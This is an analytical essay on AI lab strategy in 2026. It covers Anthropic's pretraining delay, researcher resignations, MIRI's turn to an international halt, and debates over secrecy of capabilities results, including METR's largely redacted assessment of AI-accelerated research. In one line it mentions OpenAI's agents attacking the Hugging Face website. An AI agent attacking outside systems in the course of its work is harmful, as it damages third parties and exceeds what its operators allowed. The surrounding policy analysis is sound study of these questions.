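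Anthropic also said in 2023 that it planned to commit to developing models beyond a certain capability level only if it could meet safety standards. By September 2026 it had removed a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). Amodei still says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely, but this leaves the judgement to the company.

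So Anthropic advanced the frontier as well as staying at it. It is harder to say whether the world would be safer without Anthropic, because that depends on what the other companies would have done.

On 30 November Amodei announced something closer to what Soares had asked for. Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the long first stage in which a model learns from text) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that more than 100 staff were moving to safety work. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

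StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) is a LessWrong post that quotes the announcement. Some readers wondered how much of a pause it was. One asked whether Anthropic had simply finished a round of pretraining and would spend the six weeks on later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another thought an insider would expose a fake pause. Anthropic does have plenty to work on in the meantime. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on figures Anthropic published in December, describes an unreleased internal model from November that is markedly stronger than Fable 5.2.

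Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But in September he had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and a year is nearly nine times as long as six weeks. He also said he had not wanted to slow down in 2023 because the models were so weak that studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, whereas researchers can learn a great deal from current models. Soares had thought in 2022 that researchers already had more than enough to study. The two now agree that time is valuable, though Amodei wants most of it to come from coordination and rejects a full stop.

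### Leaving, or agreeing on limits

Some Anthropic researchers have stopped unilaterally. Jacob Coxon resigned on 9 September 2026 because he feared that AI could cause human extinction. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #81* that public attention to the danger then surged. Calls for a slowdown by the heads of AI companies drew still more attention. 307th had counted only the work lost when a researcher leaves, but a public resignation can do much more than that. However, Amodei's essay a few days later gave other reasons for slowing down: the speed of recent progress, and an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the website Hugging Face.

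Joe Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, said competition made every frontier company invest too little in safety. He was leaving for METR, which evaluates AI companies' systems from outside.

In October Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to found deep learning, asked others to follow. In *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*, Bengio (2026) granted that insiders have far more information and resources than the public, but he thought the companies' safety efforts were not slowing the race enough. He quoted Coxon on the "atmosphere of almost resignation" among staff who assume that the race will go on and try to make their own part of it safe. If Coxon was right, the worried insiders 307th relied on had stopped trying to change the decision that mattered most. Bengio wanted them to join efforts such as LawZero,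 his nonprofit, to which Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million. 307th had expected people who left to flounder because they would have nothing concrete to study, but that is a much smaller problem now than in 2022.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post gave the best short argument for a company to stay. Suppose things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic rushes and gets there first, and a 60% chance if somebody else does. Anthropic should stop alone only if the time it gives up raises the others' chance by more than 20 percentage points, and a few months are unlikely to do that. The argument is sound if the numbers are right, but every company can make it. Bengio observed that each American company claims to be the only one that would use the technology morally, and they cannot all be the safest. The commenter also assumes that success is fairly likely. If the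 chances were 0.7% and 0.2%, closer to how Soares saw things, stopping would lower the chance of success by at most half a percentage point, and a little extra time could easily raise it by more.

An agreement would remove the fear of losing to a less careful rival. On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people and put safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had already suggested measuring such limits by pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text before its later training. Each company would promise not to pass a given level until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough. This falls between acting alone and signing a treaty, because the companies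 would share the limits but each would adopt them for itself.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and said he was eager to work on shared measures. But he pointed out that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A limit on loss would miss much of what makes a model capable. Companies could game it, and it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. No company has yet accepted a binding limit.

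### MIRI's turn to an international halt

In December 2022 Bensinger considered a worldwide pause unavailable, but by its strategy update of early 2024, MIRI was working for one. Malo Bourgon, its new chief executive, said MIRI had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and that politicians and the public had taken the danger more seriously than it expected. MIRI wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. If they would not, it wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop AI development later. Bourgon thought these efforts were very unlikely to succeed but more promising than any other plan he knew of.

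The update also reports a poll from late 2023 that helps to explain the change. MIRI's researchers gave a median estimate of nine years until AGI. On that estimate, 307th's 5 to 10% would add only five to eleven months, and the 25-year pieces of the toy model would still be about 15 years short of completion.

Yudkowsky and Soares argued for a halt to a wider public in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title reflects their view that a single builder anywhere is enough to kill everyone. Later that year, MIRI researchers proposed a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computing power anyone may use to train AI, track AI chips, and ban research that leads towards superintelligence. The limit would have to be low to constrain frontier models. According to 机器之心, an Anthropic co-founder said in December 2026 that most of that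 year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 calculations to train.

MIRI added to its earlier claim without withdrawing it. Soares had said only that one party's restraint helps, and a few more months are still useful to people trying to negotiate a treaty. But a company that stops alone can at best postpone a disaster that a rival could still cause, so restraint has become a much smaller part of what MIRI asks for. One person at MIRI who disagreed with the new emphasis wrote in the update that influencing decision-makers at the AI companies was likely to achieve more over the next one to three years than regulation. 307th gives a similar reason for keeping worried people inside the companies.

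Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, sees a different purpose for stopping first. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, he would resume as slowly as he could without losing. On this view, a pause could be worth much more than the time it saves directly, but only if China responds.

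Anthropic's delay could test some of this. If rivals postpone their own training or tighten their own standards in the next few months, and their internal records show that Anthropic's decision was a reason, that would support Amodei and Lifland. If they use the six weeks to take its customers and keep to their old schedules, the world will have gained very little from the delay. One case cannot settle the matter, especially since OpenAI had safety problems of its own that autumn and may have slowed down anyway. To study the effect of individual decisions, researchers could compare teams that lost their most worried members with similar teams that kept them, to see which delayed more releases over safety concerns. They could also follow doctoral students who avoided capabilities research and students who didn't, and ask judges who don't know which is which to rate their later work on alignment.

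## Does withholding results slow AI down?

A company that refuses to stop capabilities work can still decline to publish it. Bensinger thought this step was even more obvious than a pause, and a smaller sacrifice. Until it leaks, unpublished work speeds up only the company that did it, rather than everyone who would have read the paper. Even if other companies keep publishing, they have to discover the unpublished methods themselves.

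Withholding results has limited benefit, because a rival may soon make the same discovery and the company that made it first goes on using it. If that company would have built AGI first anyway, without learning much from others, withholding its results hardly changes when AGI arrives. Withholding results matters more when companies build on one another's work, as they often did before 2022. In 2017, for example, Google researchers published the transformer, the network design that OpenAI used for its GPT models.

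Bensinger also wanted companies to stop announcing that something can be done, even if they don't say how. A reader on the EA Forum agreed that such an announcement is better than a full paper, but thought it much worse than silence. Knowing that something is possible is often the first step to working out how to do it, especially for someone who knows where the discoverers had been looking. Bensinger's side agreed that this knowledge can speed others up a lot.

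An announcement can also change what rivals are willing to pay for. Suppose a project costs $20 million and would be worth $100 million if it worked. A company that gives it a 10% chance expects to get back $10 million, so it says no. If a rival then announces success, the company might raise its estimate to 50%, expect $50 million, and start work. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

Selling a product has the same effect, since anyone who tried ChatGPT could see what was possible. A company that depends on selling its best model can therefore follow only some of Bensinger's advice. One LessWrong commenter, for example, praised OpenAI for not revealing the benchmark scores of Codex, its programming model.

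### Public plans and private results

Bensinger wanted companies to be open about their alignment plans because critics can then improve them. He thought this had happened at OpenAI, whose founders announced what he considered an obviously bad plan in 2015 and later changed it. He wrote that they should have published the plan before founding the company, since hiring, structure and culture are hard to undo. He also hoped researchers would leave companies with worse plans for companies with better ones.

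He reconciled this with secrecy about capabilities by letting companies leave parts of their plans vague. *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers* allows for the possibility that a plan might depend on a company's own theory of how AGI will work, and that the company might need to be vague about that theory. He still wanted something much more concrete than a promise to be careful once AGI arrives.

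This works for criticizing a plan but less well for checking whether it is succeeding. A commenter under the challenge asked OpenAI to state its assumptions, publish predictions that could test them, and commit to changing course if the assumptions proved wrong. One assumption was that AI would become useful for alignment research before it became too dangerous to use. Outsiders can't check that assumption without knowing how capable OpenAI's models are, but Bensinger wanted companies to keep new capabilities results to themselves.

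### Which information is dangerous?

An infohazard is true information whose spread can cause harm. The commenters mostly agreed that some capabilities results are infohazards, but they disagreed about what makes them spread.

One LessWrong commenter thought hype does more harm than a quietly published paper, because it attracts competitors, points them to the most effective research and helps them raise money. The commenter thought excitement over GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had probably made it much easier for people at Google Brain to get support for PaLM, a larger model. DeepMind's Gopher, by contrast, had come out with little fanfare.

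Another commenter doubted that good work could go unnoticed in such a closely watched field. The commenter thought people ignored Gopher because it had no important new technique and showed only that DeepMind was building language models too, but paid a great deal of attention to Chinchilla, a smaller DeepMind model that was trained on more text and beat Gopher with the same amount of computation. Any rival could use that result to train a better model with the computation it had. The commenter also thought that a paper that got little publicity might do as much harm as hype if the laboratories trying to build AGI read it.

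Both mechanisms are plausible, but additional hype has less effect now that AI companies have plenty of money and attention. In 2022, the first commenter already wondered whether it was too late to prevent the hype.

The same commenter worried that a company with weak security would lose its secrets anyway. The Soviet Union tested a nuclear weapon four years after the United States, although the American project was top secret and there was no internet. Still, a four-year delay would be enormous in AI. Spies helped the Soviets, but Hiroshima had also shown everyone that a bomb could work, which supports the argument against announcements.

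Some people wanted to do capabilities research and keep it secret. One EA Forum commenter thought this could help alignment researchers. The commenter argued that someone who doesn't understand gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network step by step to reduce its errors, will be worse at alignment, and saw no fundamental difference between learning an old idea and discovering a new one. The commenter worried that this was bad advice for selfish researchers and offered to delete it. One person can keep a discovery secret much more easily than a company whose staff can take jobs elsewhere.

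Safety research can produce infohazards too. The commenter who feared that interpretability tools might expose a general search process asked whether such tools would still be worth publishing if every AGI company could use them. Soares had faced a similar question about agent foundations, the theoretical research he favoured. He wanted more people to do this research, provided they did not publish large advances that would shorten timelines. That condition requires someone to recognize such an advance before it is published.

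### MIRI's own secrecy

MIRI had tried to deal with this problem four years earlier, when Soares announced in November 2018 that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay inside MIRI unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety. In *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, Axios called this the most extreme reaction it had seen to worries about dangerous research.

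One of Soares's reasons was that it is hard to predict where a basic insight will lead. He hoped MIRI would discover something like interval arithmetic, which replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound. This tracks possible errors but doesn't make computers faster, so a discovery like it would be safe to publish. But MIRI might discover something like probability theory, which helped people invent programs that can recognize a picture of a cat. It might take MIRI a long time to find out which kind of discovery it had made.

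Soares also thought secrecy would help people think. MIRI's researchers had been flinching away from ideas if they hadn't yet considered how these might advance capabilities. At closed retreats, where everyone knew nothing would get out, they reported thinking more freely. Under the new policy, they could share an idea with colleagues and decide later whether it was safe to publish. Soares also wanted them to spend less time explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders, who had little use for them. These are good reasons for a small theoretical group to work in private, but only the danger of advancing capabilities is a reason for a large AI company to hide a method that already works.

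Soares expected withholding results to have substantial drawbacks for MIRI. It would have more trouble finding researchers, getting useful criticism and raising money, and it would lose chances to work with outsiders who cared about the same problems. The longer it held a result back, the less time others would have to build on it, and the more likely someone would waste effort rediscovering it. But on balance, he expected the policy to speed up MIRI's research significantly.

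MIRI made exceptions. Evan Hubinger joined on the understanding that his research would remain public by default, and in 2020 he published a comparison of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI. That year Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel published work on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when all the hypotheses one is considering may be wrong. MIRI warned that its public work was not representative of its research as a whole.

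In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the secret project he had been most excited about, an attempt to find a basis for AI that did not rely on gradient descent, had "largely failed". He didn't know whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong. The worry about money had not come true. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, gave MIRI $4.38 million that year, and MIRI didn't hold its usual winter fundraiser.

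Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, had told Axios that MIRI's decision would be useful if only because it "generates data" about what happens when a group stops publishing. It generated very little, because no similar project was working in the open for comparison and outsiders couldn't examine the secret work to see why it failed. The research also never came close to producing a practical AI system, so the case doesn't show whether secrecy kept a dangerous idea from anybody.

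### Quieter companies and close followers

The AI companies have since become much more secretive about their methods. OpenAI had predicted in its charter that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI left out the model's size, training data, computing power and training method, citing competition as well as safety. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its review of papers and was holding back "strategic" ones on generative AI for six months.

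Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere measure this sort of openness in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies out of 100. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the researchers changed some questions and added companies. The index also covers topics, such as how people use the models, that reveal little about how to build them. But companies were especially secretive about training data and computing power, which rivals would like to know about.

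Others have still kept up. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka compared benchmark scores for closed models and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Open-weight models are presumably further behind the closed models that companies have not released.

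These figures don't show how much of the three-to-seven-month lag comes from secrecy. A follower with too few chips would lag even if it knew every secret, while one with many chips can sometimes make up for an inferior method. A follower can also copy some of a closed model's abilities by training its own model on the closed model's answers, without learning how its makers produced those abilities. Employees take knowledge with them when they change jobs. A follower may also make the same discovery independently, which gets easier as AI does more of the research.

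The gap between leaders and followers also doesn't measure what Bensinger wanted, which was to delay the first AGI. The gap can stay the same while everyone slows down. Suppose that with open publication the leader would reach some level of ability in month 20 and its follower in month 23. If secrecy prevents the leading companies from learning from one another, the leader might get there in month 26 and the follower in month 29. The gap is still three months, but the first arrival is six months later. Secrecy could also leave the leader at month 20 and hold the follower back until month 26, which would double the gap without delaying the first arrival.

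AI progress has sped up while companies have published less, but this doesn't settle whether withholding results slows it down. The companies have also spent far more on computing power and started using AI to do their research, and progress might have been faster still if they had published more.

### What outsiders lose

Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check the companies. In November 2026, METR published findings based on Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the estimate's range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

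According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact anything non-public from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers", which is the reason Bensinger had given for silence. METR could state its broad conclusions freely and say where they depended on redacted material. But much of that material had several plausible interpretations, so readers had to trust METR's choice among them.

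Anthropic's public account of how much AI had sped up its research differed in an important way from its confidential one. In August 2026, it told the public that the speedup was considerable but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the confidential version was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

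Anthropic could have published that estimate without explaining how it had achieved the speed-up. Publishing the number might encourage a rival to automate more of its own research, but Anthropic had already said publicly that AI was making its work significantly faster. There is a much stronger case for hiding the methods than for hiding how close the speed-up was to a factor of two.

Ajeya Cotra of METR had argued for more openness in September, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026). She wrote that competitors learn about each other's work mainly from public documents, because sharing details privately is socially and legally difficult. She wanted companies to publish enough about their safety practices for others to copy them. Outsiders could then help set safety standards and judge whether the evaluators had done their job properly. If she is right about how competitors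 learn, publishing capabilities research probably does help them, as Bensinger thought. But if companies publish nothing, their competitors also can't learn from them how to make AI safer.

OpenAI took a different approach that November and released its record of pretraining loss, measured on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. If a model gives probability pᵢ to the piece of text that actually comes next, its average loss over N pieces is:

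loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

A model that always gives the right piece a probability of one half has a loss of about 0.69, and a perfect predictor has a loss of zero.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) used figures for 13 models to calculate how fast OpenAI's pretraining loss was falling. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they came out almost three years apart. Most of the progress between them must have come from later stages of training. Toby Ord, a philosopher, suspected that the shape of the curve was an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admitted that its sample of code was small. People outside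 OpenAI could have this argument because the company had published the numbers.

The release also gave any rival unsure whether to spend more on pretraining a good reason to do so, even though OpenAI had not published its methods. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, praised OpenAI's "great and rare transparency" and took the figures as confirmation that pretraining was still producing gains. The record included an internal model that did better than any OpenAI had released. The release was very close to the kind of announcement Bensinger wanted companies to avoid.

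Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, admitted that the figures gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. Mowshowitz called on Anthropic, Google and others to publish their own figures. Jared Kaplan published Anthropic's in his reply of 4 December, so OpenAI's release at least helped start an exchange. Whether it was worthwhile depends on whether the companies use the figures to agree on limits or just to compete harder.

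To measure how much withholding results slows AI down, researchers would need records that only the companies have, showing when each company discovered a method, when it became public, when rivals started using it and where those rivals learned it. METR or a similar group could collect these records confidentially and publish only averages. But companies try hardest to hide their best methods, and rivals probably look hardest for them, so comparing published methods with secret ones would be misleading.

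A company could run a better test, based on DeepMind's six-month delay, by choosing at random which of its less sensitive papers to publish at once and which to hold for six months. If rivals later revealed when they had adopted each method and how much it had helped, researchers could estimate how much the delay had slowed those rivals. Researchers could also ask OpenAI's rivals what their pretraining budgets were before and after 22 November 2026, and why any had increased. If they spent more because of the loss record, Bensinger was right to worry about announcements that leave out the method.
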